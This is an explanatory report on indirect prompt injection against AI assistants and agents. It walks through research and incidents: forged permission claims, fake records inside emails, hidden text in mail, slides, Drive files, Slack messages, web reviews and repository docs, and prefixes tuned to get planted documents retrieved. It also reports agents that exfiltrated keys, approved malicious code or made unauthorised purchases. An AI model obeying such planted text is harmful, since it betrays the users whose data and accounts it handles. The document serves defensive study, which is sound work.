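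The researchers tested two detectors made by Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, which score each email for how suspicious it looks. They measured how well each detector separated the attack emails from the harmless ones using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless email, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Prompt Guard's AUROC was 0.43, so it rated the harmless email more suspicious slightly more often than the attack. Prompt Guard 2's was 0.59.

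The detectors did poorly, but the task was close to impossible because they were given only the email, and whether a claim of permission is false depends on what the user has permitted. The test shows that a filter cannot tell a false claim from a true one when both use the same wording. It covered only two detectors and one set of artificial emails, so other detectors may perform differently.

The researchers gave the same emails to an assistant that could send replies. When the user had asked only for a summary, an assistant running on Llama 3.3 70B still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission. It also replied to 49.8% of the neutral ones, so the false claim explained only a small part of the problem. SecAlign, a version of the model with extra training against prompt injection, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively. The researchers suggest that this training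 addressed suspicious phrasing but not the limits of the user's request.

A stronger test had one model write attacks and revise them after feedback. The model had three runs of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios to make an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send an email the user had not authorised. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the original emails, and its first attempt worked 61.4% of the time. Its most common trick was forging an earlier message from the user. The best emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

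These rates probably overstate the danger to a product like Dana's. The attacking model had the assistant's confidential instructions, which told the assistant to act without asking the user first. Any unauthorised email counted as a success, even a harmless confirmation. The assistant also could not look anything up, and searching the user's sent mail would have exposed many of the forged messages.

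Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's formal argument depends on whether the assistant can check what it reads. Suppose an email tells Dana's assistant that her manager has approved a deposit, and the assistant cannot verify it. Real and forged approvals look the same to the assistant, so it must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both cases. Its chance of paying on a forged approval is *p*, and its chance of refusing a real one is 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

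The theorem holds for any decision-maker, including a human clerk with the same email and no telephone. It depends on missing evidence, so it stops applying once the assistant can consult a trusted record of approvals or ask Dana. The two researchers acknowledge that such indistinguishable cases may not exist in every deployment, but they expect them to become more common as agents work with less supervision. A developer can also choose which error to accept, for example by blocking all unverified payments while letting the assistant confirm meetings. This fixed rule will sometimes delay a genuine payment, but many firms would accept that.

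### Planted text that gives no command

Planted text can also work without containing a request or a claim of permission. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) distinguishes instruction injection, in which the model mistakes untrusted data for an instruction, from data injection, in which it mistakes untrusted data for trusted data. Examples of trusted data include the sender's address that a mail service records and the list of actions an agent has already taken.

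Dana's mail tool returns each message as a record with separate fields for the sender and the body. Suppose part of the newsletter's body looks like the start of another record, an email from the venue with a new quote of £5,200. The mail software treats all of it as the newsletter's text, but the model may process it as two emails. In following Dana's request, the assistant would then compare the forged quote with the £4,500 budget and tell Priya that they can't afford the course.

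The forged record differs from an ordinary lie because it hides who is making the claim. If the newsletter said under its own name that the venue had raised its prices, the assistant could treat that as a furniture firm's claim about another business.

Choi and colleagues first tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 157 cases, with questions such as who wrote the first comment in a list. The models gave the attacker's answer in 31.3–43.3% of attacks on records such as emails and calendar entries, and in 33.3–100% of attacks on web page elements. The forgeries did not need the correct punctuation to work, which is another difference from SQL injection, where a database would reject inexact syntax. Stripping punctuation from untrusted text stopped most of the attacks but also damaged web addresses and file paths, and the models then answered fewer ordinary questions correctly.

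The group then used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for testing agents. Against an agent running on GPT-5.2 with no added defences, 0.2% of 935 instruction injections and 49.1% of 108 data injections succeeded. Prompt Guard 2 flagged about a third of the instruction attacks and none of the data attacks. A defence that checks whether an agent's actions match the user's request let through 94 of the 108 data attacks. This is expected when the agent is still doing the user's task. Only strict tracking of where every value came from stopped all the data attacks, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

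The comparison between 0.2% and 49.1% is not quite fair, because AgentDojo's instruction attacks have been public since 2024 and developers have had time to train models against attacks like them, whereas the data attacks were new. Newer instruction attacks might succeed more often, and training against forged records might reduce the 49.1%.

The attacks also worked on three real products, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which are agents that write and run software. Choi and colleagues made a stranger's comment appear to come from a project's maintainer. They also forged the record of a code review, so the agents approved a malicious change without having looked at it. All three asked the user to confirm the action, but the explanation they displayed relied on the forged record and made the action look safe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

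The common description of prompt injection as "instructions hidden in data" fits only some of these attacks. The table applies that description to three things Dana's newsletter might contain.

| Planted text | What the assistant gets wrong | Would ignoring every command in data prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A command to forward Dana's files | Who is giving the instruction | Yes |
| A false claim that Dana's manager has approved a deposit | Whether the approval is real | Only if the assistant also ignores claims of approval, including true ones |
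| Text that looks like a separate email from the venue | Who supplied the figures | No, because the only instruction it follows is Dana's |

Choi and colleagues class data injection as a form of indirect prompt injection. This stretches the usual definition, since the model follows only the user's instructions, but the attacker needs the same access and can do similar damage. To prevent it, an assistant has to keep the sender's address separate from what the sender wrote, even though both are data in the same email.

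## Emails, shared files and web pages as delivery routes

An attacker's text has no effect until software copies it into a model's context. Dana's assistant reads her mail and files, and other products also read calendars, chat channels, web pages and code. These routes differ in who can write to them, what makes the assistant read them, how much of the text a person sees, and which security checks the text must pass.

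### Text that only the machine reads

A mail program or browser displays a message or page by following formatting instructions written by its author. The author can hide words from human readers by matching their colour to the background, shrinking them to almost nothing or marking them as hidden. The software that supplies text to an AI assistant often ignores this formatting and passes on the underlying text, so the assistant receives the hidden words along with the visible ones.

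Programs keep other text where people seldom look. A presentation has speaker notes, a web page can contain comments that browsers don't display, and an image may have a written description for blind readers. Files also carry metadata, such as a title, an author's name and keywords. All of these have legitimate uses, so a developer cannot simply remove them. For example, an assistant that skipped speaker notes would summarise many presentations badly.

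Some web agents work from screenshots, so white text on a white page is about as hard for the model to read as it is for the user. Screenshots don't help against a visible instruction near the end of a long thread. Attackers may not need to hide the instruction at all, since people ask for summaries to avoid reading the original.

### Email and calendar entries

Anyone who has Dana's address can put text in her mailbox. Tenable's *Why Google’s Warning Highlights Critical Risk of AI Context-Injection Attacks* points out that people outside an organisation can send calendar invitations just as easily. Dana's assistant may read an email because she asks for a summary, because a search returns it, or because the product processes new mail as it arrives. If she asks about the week's meetings, the assistant may read the text of every invitation. The attacks on Gemini that Schneier presents used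 both invitations and emails.

In *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*, Martin and Yeung (2024), of the security company HiddenLayer, tested the email route on Gemini, the assistant that Google builds into Gmail, Slides and Drive. They sent themselves an email containing instructions in white text and then asked Gemini about it. Gemini told them that their password was compromised and gave them a look-alike web address for changing it. In a more playful version of the test, Gemini returned a poem instead of a summary.

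The same idea still worked the following summer. TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025) describes a report by Marco Figueroa, submitted through 0din, Mozilla's reward programme for AI vulnerabilities. His hidden text made Gemini add a false security warning and a phone number to call for help to an email summary. Google said it was strengthening its defences and had seen no sign of anyone using the method in a real attack.

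Figueroa's email had no attachment or direct link, two of the main things mail filters inspect. Filters also check whether a message came from the domain it claims, but an attacker can pass that check by writing from their own account. That leaves a few sentences of ordinary prose, which a filter is unlikely to block unless it was designed with AI assistants in mind.

*Co-Pilot, Disengage Autophish*, published by the security company Permiso in March 2026, describes a similar weakness in Microsoft's Copilot. Researchers added instructions to the end of emails and requested summaries through Outlook's "Summarize" button, the Copilot chat pane beside the mailbox, and Copilot in Teams. Copilot detected obvious instructions and would not summarize those emails. When the email was longer and more natural, the Outlook button sometimes gave a normal summary, and the chat pane usually ignored the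 instruction or refused. Teams gave a normal summary followed by the attacker's text.

Someone using Copilot would have no reason to expect three different levels of protection. Permiso also argues that people trust a warning in a Copilot summary more than the same warning at the bottom of an email. This is plausible, but the company did not test it on anyone. Permiso also describes individual results without saying how many emails it tried. Microsoft reproduced the problem within five days of the report, finished distributing a fix on March 11 and listed the vulnerability publicly the next day.

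### Shared documents

A shared document's editors can write to it. On a service such as Google Drive, a stranger can also create a file and share it with the victim, who may never open it. Martin and Yeung showed why this matters.

The first attack used a single presentation. Instructions in the speaker notes of each slide, where an audience would not see them, caused Gemini to replace its summary with five lines of verse made from the lyrics of a 1980s pop song. The user did not have to ask for a summary, because Gemini started one as soon as the user opened its sidebar.

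Martin and Yeung tested Gemini with two Drive files, a rant about bananas and a file with an unrelated title that contained the instructions. When they asked for a summary of the first file, Gemini followed the instructions in the second. They then shared the second file with another account that had no file about bananas. Gemini correctly reported that it could find nothing about bananas, but it offered to summarise the shared file. The attack succeeded across accounts after they used a title that mentioned bananas, which suggests that the title affected what Gemini retrieved.

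A person who asks about one file has no reason to inspect another. Drive's permissions would not prevent the attack either, because the victim was allowed to open both files.

Google closed the Gmail report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and told the researchers that it already knew about the Slides problem and considered that intended too. SC Media reported the same classification at the time. Google was right in the narrow sense that Gemini was reading material the user had permission to read. But users who ask for a summary don't want a stranger to decide what it contains. Google now treats such reports differently.

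*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google pays outside researchers who find these attacks, reproduces each one, and generates variants to train and test its defences. Some defences are fixed rules, which can require the user's confirmation, clean up web addresses or restrict which tools Gemini may use in sequence. Google also trains the model to disregard instructions in data. A Google help page now warns customers that an attacker may share malicious content with them and rely on them to refer to it in a prompt.

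Gavish writes that this training has reduced the success rate of attacks, but that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. He gives no figure for the reduction, so outsiders can see that Google changed its policy and added controls, but not how many attacks still get through.

Shared documents carry a further risk because an assistant can write to them as well as read them. *Hidden Prompt Can Make Microsoft Copilot Spread Through Word Docs* (McCann, 2026) reports that the researcher Håkon Måløy found a way for hidden instructions in Word files to replicate through Copilot as people used it on their documents. A trusted colleague could then unknowingly share a file containing an outsider's text. Måløy told Microsoft in March 2026. By late July the company had partly mitigated the problem, but the broader kind of attack still worked.

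### Workplace chat

A firm's chat system can carry poisoned text, as email can, even though the firm's own staff write most of the messages. Many firms connect automated feeds that post customers' tickets or alerts from other software, and employees paste in text from elsewhere. A disgruntled or compromised member of staff can also post poisoned text directly.

The best-known early case, from August 2024, relied on an insider. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack on Slack AI, a feature that answers questions by searching a workspace's messages. The researchers played both attacker and victim. The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. The victim had stored a secret key for a software service in a private channel. When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, the search returned both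 the key and the attacker's instruction, and the answer contained a link that would send the key to the attacker if the victim clicked it.

The attacker never gained access to the private channel. Slack's permissions let every member search public channels, so the victim's own search retrieved both the attacker's message and the secret. The answer cited only the private channel, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results, so the victim would have struggled to find out what had happened.

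Slack at first judged the evidence insufficient and said that searching public channels was intended behaviour. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Slack announced a patch one day after PromptArmor published. Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels* quotes Slack as saying that the attack needed "very limited and specific circumstances". At that point, the company had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

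Newer chat assistants can do more than search. On June 23, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Tag, an agent that works inside Slack. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026) explains that in a shared channel, the agent uses credentials configured by an administrator, no matter who makes the request. By default, anyone who can join the channel can direct the agent within the limits of those credentials, though a firm can add its own login requirements.

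An agent can read messages that nobody addressed to it. Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds* explains that Claude Tag answers direct messages, follows threads it has joined, and replies to other channel messages when it judges a reply useful. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room*, the agent connects one engineer's theory with another's evidence and starts an investigation, though neither engineer mentioned it. Anthropic switches the agent off by default in channels with guests, and always in channels shared with another company. This closes the simplest route for outsiders, but their text can still reach the agent through feeds or when someone pastes it into a channel.

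Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Tag* reports tests on a version of Claude Tag that ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The testers put instructions into Slack messages and pasted tickets, some phrased as if a teammate had written them, then made neutral requests such as asking for a summary of the ticket. Claude refused every planted instruction and pointed it out. Part of the protection comes from the tool that fetches channel history, which labels the messages as untrusted data before the model reads them.

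Pluto Security found that the agent ignored messages that Slack had stamped as coming from an app, but it cautions that it tried a limited set of attacks and that the model will not always behave the same way. The start-up Tego AI disagrees with Pluto Security about what can start the agent. In a July 14 press release carried in CPO Magazine's *Tego AI Finds Claude Tag Slack Integration Can Trigger Unauthorized Enterprise Actions* (2026), Tego AI said that automated messages containing the plain text "@Claude" had made the agent retrieve internal information, post it in Slack and delete the original. Anthropic disputed that plain "@Claude" text or automated messages could start a session under the default settings.

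Different settings may explain the conflict, but neither account proves this. The answer matters most for attacks that occur when no one is using the agent, because during the working day an employee who asks for a channel summary may bring an automated message into the context anyway.

### Web pages and AI browsers

The owner of a website controls its pages, but visitors often write much of what is on them. A shop page may combine the shop's own text with a seller's description and dozens of reviews. An assistant reads the page because the user asked about it or because it ranked high enough for a search to return it.

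Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, tested attacks that need only a reviewer's or seller's access to an online shop. They placed instructions only in the reviews, ratings and sellers' product information of a working replica shop. Two web agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, shopped there with either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash as the underlying model. The attacks succeeded in 41.67% to 68.59% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model.

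Attacks on the shopper, such as making an unwanted purchase or disclosing personal details, worked in about half the runs. The requested task was usually still completed, so a shopper who checked only whether the right item had arrived would often have noticed nothing. The rates are probably higher than they would be for a current product, because both models date from 2025 and the team kept only attack templates that ran reliably in pilot tests on other models.

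Browsers have long protected users from hostile pages through the same-origin policy, which stops code on one site from reading a user's data on another. For example, a script on a discussion forum cannot read the mail a user has open in another tab. An agent built into the browser can open that mail on the user's behalf, which is why SecurityWeek describes browsers with such agents as breaking the policy by design. Hackread's *Researchers Warn of Data Exposure Risks in Claude Chrome Extension* adds that websites treat the agent's clicks as the user's own, and that the agent can reach any service where the user is logged in.

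At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity demonstrated an attack that used one comment in a discussion thread on X. When a user gave OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, a harmless request involving the thread, the comment let the attacker control the browser's agent across the user's logged-in sites. According to SecurityWeek, attackers could use this technique, and a separate one against Claude in Chrome, to take over accounts, spread phishing messages and make unauthorised Amazon purchases.

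The Atlas comment was in plain view, but to a human reader it was one reply among many. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that Zenity also found weaknesses in Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Microsoft Edge. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* says that an email or a calendar invitation could also start an attack. Attackers can therefore still use the older routes against an AI browser, which reads mail and calendars as web pages and can then act on every other site the user has open. Zenity sells protection for AI agents, and a conference demonstration shows that an attack can work but not how often it would.

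### Code repositories and their documentation

Programmers keep a project's code, documentation, task lists and bug reports in a repository. On a public repository, almost anyone can report a bug or comment on a proposed change, as the stranger did in Choi and colleagues' attack on coding agents. Changing the files usually requires a maintainer's approval, but an attacker can avoid this by publishing their own repository and waiting for a developer to use it.

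A coding agent reads a project's documentation to learn how to build and test the software, and some agents load certain files automatically. Pluto Security found that when Claude Tag copied a repository, it loaded the CLAUDE.md file as part of the project's configuration. Because this file is meant for instructions to the agent, it is presented to the model with more authority than an ordinary document.

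In the tests, Claude followed a harmless rule in that file about how to begin a summary, without opening the file itself. It declined to follow rules to post to a channel or add a tracking tag. The testers also wrote a troubleshooting guide with instructions to include details of the computer's environment in every fault report, which could expose secrets. Claude filed a report but left out those details and warned that the template looked like an attempt to extract data.

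Nothing in the guide was obviously an attack, and a human reviewer could easily have approved it. Security scanners for code look mainly for flaws in programs, so they may miss malicious instructions in documentation. Attackers can also hide text in a documentation page's comments, which remain in the underlying file but don't appear in the formatted version.

### The same text in 36 places

In *Where You Inject Matters* (October 2026), Guo, Liu and colleagues found that the location of an injected instruction changes the result, so an attacker has reason to consider more than which route is easiest to write to. They built 30 long tasks involving programming, everyday tools such as email and banking, and team software such as Slack. They then moved identical instructions between 36 locations and counted only the runs in which the agent had read the text.

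A programming agent running on GPT-5.4 followed injected instructions 2.6 times as often when they were in repository documentation as when they were in code or data files. The documentation consisted of a README, which introduces a project, and a TODO file, which lists outstanding work. The researchers call this the trust region effect.

Most of it came from two of the seven malicious goals, as these success rates show.

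| Goal of the planted text | README | TODO | Code file | Data file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a list of every file in the project | 86% | 61% | 19% | 30% |
| Write database code open to SQL injection | 79% | 59% | 11% | 28% |
| Copy the system's account file | 17% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Write a selection program biased towards some groups | 0% | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| Delete the system's account file | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

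The agent was most easily misled into doing things a programmer might plausibly do, and text in these four places never made it delete the account file. For the biased program, code and data files worked slightly better than documentation.

A likely explanation is that documentation often tells programmers what to do, whereas a table of temperatures does not. The tasks also began by asking the agent to look through the project, including its documentation, to understand the context, which may have given the README and TODO files extra authority. Guo and colleagues measured only behaviour and say explaining it would require studying the models' internal workings.

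The same text was far more effective in a tool's description, which the agent receives along with its list of available functions. With the text there, GPT-5.4 copied the account file 100% of the time and deleted it 67% of the time. Few strangers can edit a tool's description, but the supplier of an add-on can, so a developer who installs one is trusting its descriptions as well as its code.

The locations where injected instructions worked best differed between models. GPT-4o, an older model, followed 55–64% of instructions in web pages and reviews but only 19–36% of those in emails, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable to text in cloud documents and calendar entries. An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim uses would find it hard to choose a location. Even GPT-5.4 was unreliable at predicting the best one. On the everyday tasks, its first choice worked 42% of the time, compared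 with 53% for a fixed ranking based on earlier results.

Location made little difference for the most resistant models because they rarely followed the injected instructions. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did so at most 2.6% of the time in any of the three groups of tasks. However, the instructions all used one fixed template. When the researchers trained another model to write better instructions, the success rate against GPT-5.4 on 30 everyday test cases rose from zero to 33.3%, so a low success rate with the template does not mean that a route is safe.

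Guo and colleagues also examined failed attacks in which the agent had read the planted text. On the everyday tasks, GPT-5.4 ignored the instruction in 66.8% of these cases and explicitly refused it in 33.2%. GPT-4o ignored it in 81.3% and refused it in 0.7%, and in the rest it tried to comply but failed. An agent that ignores an instruction gives the user a normal answer and no warning. A company that monitored only refusals would miss about two-thirds of the failed attempts on GPT-5.4, and the planted text would still be there for the next assistant to read.

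The table compares the main routes. The last column lists existing protections that the text can pass without breaking any rule.

| Route | Who can write to it | What makes the assistant read it | What a person sees | Checks it can pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone with the address | A request for a summary, a search, or the email's arrival | The formatted message, without hidden text | Filters for attachments, links and forged senders |
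| Calendar invitation | Usually anyone with the address | A question about meetings | The title, and the description if they open it | Much the same filters as email |
| Shared document | Editors, anyone who can share a file with the user, and sometimes an assistant | A request about that file or a related one, or opening the assistant's sidebar | The page or slide, often without notes and comments | File permissions |
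| Workplace chat | Staff, permitted guests, and automated feeds | A question, a mention, or the assistant's own monitoring of a channel | Messages in channels they follow | Workspace membership and channel permissions |
| Web page | The site's owner, sellers, reviewers and commenters | A search, or a request involving the page | Often nothing, if the agent browses alone | The same-origin policy, because the agent acts as the user |
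| Code repository | Maintainers, and anyone who can report a fault or comment | A programming task, or automatic loading of project files | Formatted documentation, without hidden comments | Code review and scanners that look for faulty code |

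## Whether the planted text is ever retrieved

The model read the furniture-hire firm's newsletter because Dana's assistant searched for the venue's name and the newsletter happened to mention it. If the firm had written only about chairs, an instruction in the newsletter would have stayed in the mailbox unread. Unlike someone who types into a chatbot, an attacker who plants text can fail without any model resisting the instruction, because a model may never read it.

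### Three chances multiplied together

A planted instruction does harm only if the assistant reads it, the model obeys it and the resulting action works. The chance of all three is

P(harm) = P(read) × P(obeyed, if read) × P(action succeeds, if obeyed).

Suppose an attacker emails Dana an instruction to send her budget file to an outside address. Using invented numbers, say there is a 20% chance that her assistant reads the email in a given week, a 5% chance that the model then obeys, and a 50% chance that the firm's mail system lets the file out. The chance that the file leaks that week is 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.005, or one in 200. If the attacker puts the same instruction in a calendar invitation and Dana asks about her meetings every Monday, the chance that the assistant reads it rises to 100% and the risk of a leak to 2.5%. The developer would have to cut the chance of obedience from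 5% to 1% to bring the risk back to one in 200.

One in 200 is a small risk for Dana, but an attacker who wrote to 10,000 people like her could expect about 50 successes. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* that a single document in a chatbot's knowledge base can have a similar reach.

The factors are not independent, because wording that helps a document get retrieved may also change how the model responds to it. Researchers therefore measure each factor only among cases that passed the previous step. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) does this for attacks on an assistant's saved notes, multiplying the rates at which the false note is written, retrieved and used. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) splits success into reachability, the share of sessions in which the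 agent opens the poisoned file, and compliance, the share of those sessions in which it runs the attacker's command.

A low attack success rate can partly reflect agents never reading the planted text. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, ran 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on simulated tasks in apps for things like email and payments. In the version of the tasks with the most hazards, agents followed planted text in an average of 10.2% of runs, but the text reached them in only 56.0% of runs. When they read it, they followed it 19.5% of the time.

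More capable agents came across more of the planted hazards, presumably because they look through more of the user's records. Most tasks also had a sentence added telling the agent to read the user's texts or emails, which probably raised the 56% figure.

### How a search chooses what the model reads

Many assistants search by meaning as well as by matching words. An embedding model converts each document into one long list of numbers, called a vector, and does the same to the user's query. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

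sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors' numbers pair by pair and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies the vectors' lengths. The answer is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Real embedding models use hundreds or thousands of numbers per vector, but the calculation is the same with two. A query at (4, 3) and a document at (3, 4) have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while a document at (−3, 4) scores 0 against the same query.

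The application ranks the documents by similarity to the query and copies the top K into the context. A planted document therefore gets in only if it is more similar to the query than the K-th best genuine document is.

Say K is 5 and Dana asks what the venue has quoted for June. The similarities below are invented.

| Document | Similarity to Dana's question |
|---|---|
| The venue's quote | 0.84 |
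| Forwarded thread about the quote | 0.79 |
| Last year's quote | 0.74 |
| The venue's brochure | 0.71 |
| A note about parking at the venue | 0.66 |
| Planted email containing only a command | 0.15 |
| Planted email with the same command and a paragraph on the venue's June events | 0.69 |

A planted email must score above 0.66 to be retrieved. The bare command scores far lower, but the email about June events ranks fifth and displaces the parking note. If Dana's mailbox held only three messages about the venue, the fifth-best genuine document might score 0.30, and a much cruder planted email would be retrieved. The attacker normally doesn't know the question or what else is in the mailbox.

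### How often malicious text ranks high enough

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted text is retrieved, using 11 standard collections that ranged from about 26,000 scientific papers to 8.8 million web passages. They took 100 natural queries from each collection, added one malicious document per query and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. Each malicious document contained an instruction for the model to answer "Yes" whatever the question was.

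On its own, this text never reached the top five results in any collection. The researchers then added a short prefix, usually about ten tokens long, chosen to make the document more similar to the query. With the prefix, the search returned the document almost every time on most collections. On the two hardest collections, with a prefix of about 15 tokens, it typically returned the document more than 80% of the time. The search also returned the document almost every time across eight embedding models, though the team compared the models on only one collection, of financial questions. With commercial embedding services, a prefix cost between $0.21 and $0.76 per query.

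The attack was more likely to fail when genuine documents closely matched the query, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. In a biomedical collection where the attack always worked, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the query of about 0.64. Among the web passages, it averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and reached 0.82 when it failed. By the same logic, Dana is safer asking about a subject that many of her emails cover than about one that few mention.

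Both headline results describe extreme attackers. The text that never ranked was unrelated to any of the queries, and the team tested it with only one embedding model. Someone who wants an assistant to find a document would at least mention the right subject, as Martin and Yeung did by mentioning bananas in their file's title. The attacker with the prefix knew the query in advance and could consult the victim system's embedding model.

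Prefixes built with one embedding model did not always work against others. Those built with a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's, while those built with OpenAI's worked an average of 74% of the time across the models tested. Chang and colleagues suspect that an attacker needs to know, or guess well, what kind of embedding model the target uses. The wording of the query mattered less. Paraphrasing the queries reduced retrieval by less than ten percentage points on most collections.

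Researchers worked on getting false documents retrieved before they combined this with planted commands. PoisonedRAG, by Zou, Geng, Wang and Jia, inserted documents designed both to match a chosen question and to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. Chang and colleagues report that one such document, with the question copied at the front, made Llama 2 7B give the wrong answer 58% of the time on a set of search questions. They got the same rate with a two-token prefix.

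### A test on real email

The group then ran complete attacks on the Enron archive, a large public collection of a real company's email. They chose one user with a long history, had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten questions that this person might often ask, and planted one malicious email for each question. In the most serious test, the email was meant to trigger a script that would steal private login keys from the user's computer.

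A team of GPT-4o agents ran the script in 80% of trials with the most effective version of the email. A single GPT-4o agent with the same kinds of tools ran it in 2–4%. The search returned the malicious email every time in both set-ups, so retrieval cannot explain the difference. Chang and colleagues suggest that the team's code-running agent has little reason to be suspicious, because it receives the script from another agent and sees neither the email nor the user's question.

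The email test also suggests that an attacker who knows what Dana will ask may not need an optimised prefix. A malicious email that began with the user's question reached the top five results every time in four of the five GPT-4o tests, and 56% of the time in the other, even though the agents often reworded the question before searching.

An attacker may not know this much about a stranger, although some questions are easy to guess. The experiment covers only ten known questions, one person's mail and two versions of a model from 2024. The 80% result is therefore evidence that the whole chain can work, but little evidence of how often an attacker without that knowledge would succeed against a current assistant.

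### Documents that were already relevant

Chang and colleagues did not test systems with a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results before the main model reads them. In *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), Yin, Wang and colleagues included a reranker in a simulated shopping assistant. They took products that already ranked sixth or tenth for a shopper's query, added attack text to their descriptions and ran the search again. The search kept ten products, and the reranker passed five to the main model, which recommended three.

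The table gives averages for products that started in tenth place. For the third column, the researchers guaranteed that the search would return the product, as earlier studies had done.

| Text added to the product's description | Search still returned it | Recommended, with retrieval guaranteed | Recommended, with a real search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed command to override the task | 59% | 44% | 15% |
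| Model-written text in the style of reasoning | 95% | 50% | 54% |
| Model-written text in the style of a review | 92% | 55% | 47% |
| Wording that a model refined through repeated attempts | 88% | 57% | 40% |
| Strings computed from the target model's internals (three methods) | 71–77% | 1–2% | 1–2% |

The fixed command lost most of its effect because adding it to the description made the description match the shopper's query less well. The reasoning-style text did slightly better with a real search because it tended to repeat the query. The computed strings hardly worked under either condition because the reranker left them near the bottom.

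A reranker can make an attack more likely to succeed. The one in this experiment was a language model, so planted text could influence it too. When retrieval was guaranteed, reordering the results raised the attacks' success rate by an average of 16.5 percentage points, and cutting the list to five results lowered it by only 4.6 points.

The 59% is compatible with Chang and colleagues' finding that plain attack text never ranks, because Yin and colleagues started with products that the search already returned and tested whether the added text hurt their ranking. A seller on a shopping site is in that situation, and so is the furniture-hire firm whenever Dana asks about furniture. The figures may not apply to other systems, because the team tested only product search and used one small model that they picked partly because it was easy to attack.

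### Routes that skip the ranking

If Dana says "summarise my latest email", the software picks the message by date, so the model reads it whatever its wording. An assistant that summarises the page open in the browser doesn't need to search for it either, and some coding agents load certain project files automatically. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* gives one such file, AGENTS.md, a reachability of 1 by construction because it is always loaded, whereas the agent has to choose to open a README.

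Many tests of prompt injection use a route like this for every trial. Chang and colleagues list several, such as planting the text in the "latest email" and having the user ask for that email, or building a collection containing only the malicious document. They give AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Choi and colleagues used, as one example.

Designing a test this way makes sense because a run in which the model never sees the planted text can't show whether the model would obey it. Guo and colleagues made a similar choice when they counted only the runs in which the agent had read the text. The resulting figure is the second factor in the product, and treating it as the whole risk overstates the danger to an assistant that searches a large collection. It needs much less correction for an assistant that processes every email on arrival.

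Testing a model by giving it the planted text directly can also understate the risk. In the Enron test, a single agent on GPT-4o-mini ran the malicious script 4% of the time when the researchers supplied the bare instruction directly, and 26% of the time when it searched for and found the email with the optimised prefix. The prefix was meant to aid retrieval, but it evidently also made the agent more likely to obey, at least in this small sample.

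### Guessing where an agent will go

An attacker who plants text has to predict where the agent will go, as investigators do when they trace a rogue agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* sorts agents' paths by how easy they are to predict. Some agents return to the same place repeatedly. Others follow a sequence that an observer can extend, such as contacting an organisation's employees one after another. The hardest to predict have only a recognisable habit, such as targeting a certain kind of organisation.

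An attacker can estimate how likely an ordinary assistant is to read planted text. If Dana's assistant checks her calendar every Monday, it will almost certainly read an invitation the attacker sends her. When it searches for a venue in Leeds, it will probably visit a few well-known listing sites, but an outsider can't predict which pages it will read during an open-ended research task.

The agent also has to reach the planted text before it finishes its task. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) placed instructions at five points in an agent's sequence of tool calls, across 20 scenarios. Between the first and third positions, the odds of success fell about threefold with each step. In ten scenarios, the attack worked only when the text was in the first position. In another scenario, text in the third position worked because the agent's ordinary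 task needed three tools. An attacker is therefore better off planting text in the first thing an agent is likely to open than in something it might consult later.

### Keeping pages out of the context

A defender can try to block malicious documents at the search stage, before a model reads them. Chang and colleagues tried paraphrasing the user's query, rejecting text that looked unnatural, and masking random words. The first two stopped working once the attacker adapted to them, and masking made little difference in the first place.

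*SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that examines the top 100 search results before the model sees any. It scores each page on how relevant it is to the query, how much it resembles search-engine spam (with repeated keywords or copied passages, for example), and how likely its text is to contain instructions. The score also accounts for combinations, so a page can look more suspicious if it is both highly relevant and full of instructions. The filter withholds pages that score above a fixed threshold and replaces them with the next results down until it has ten.

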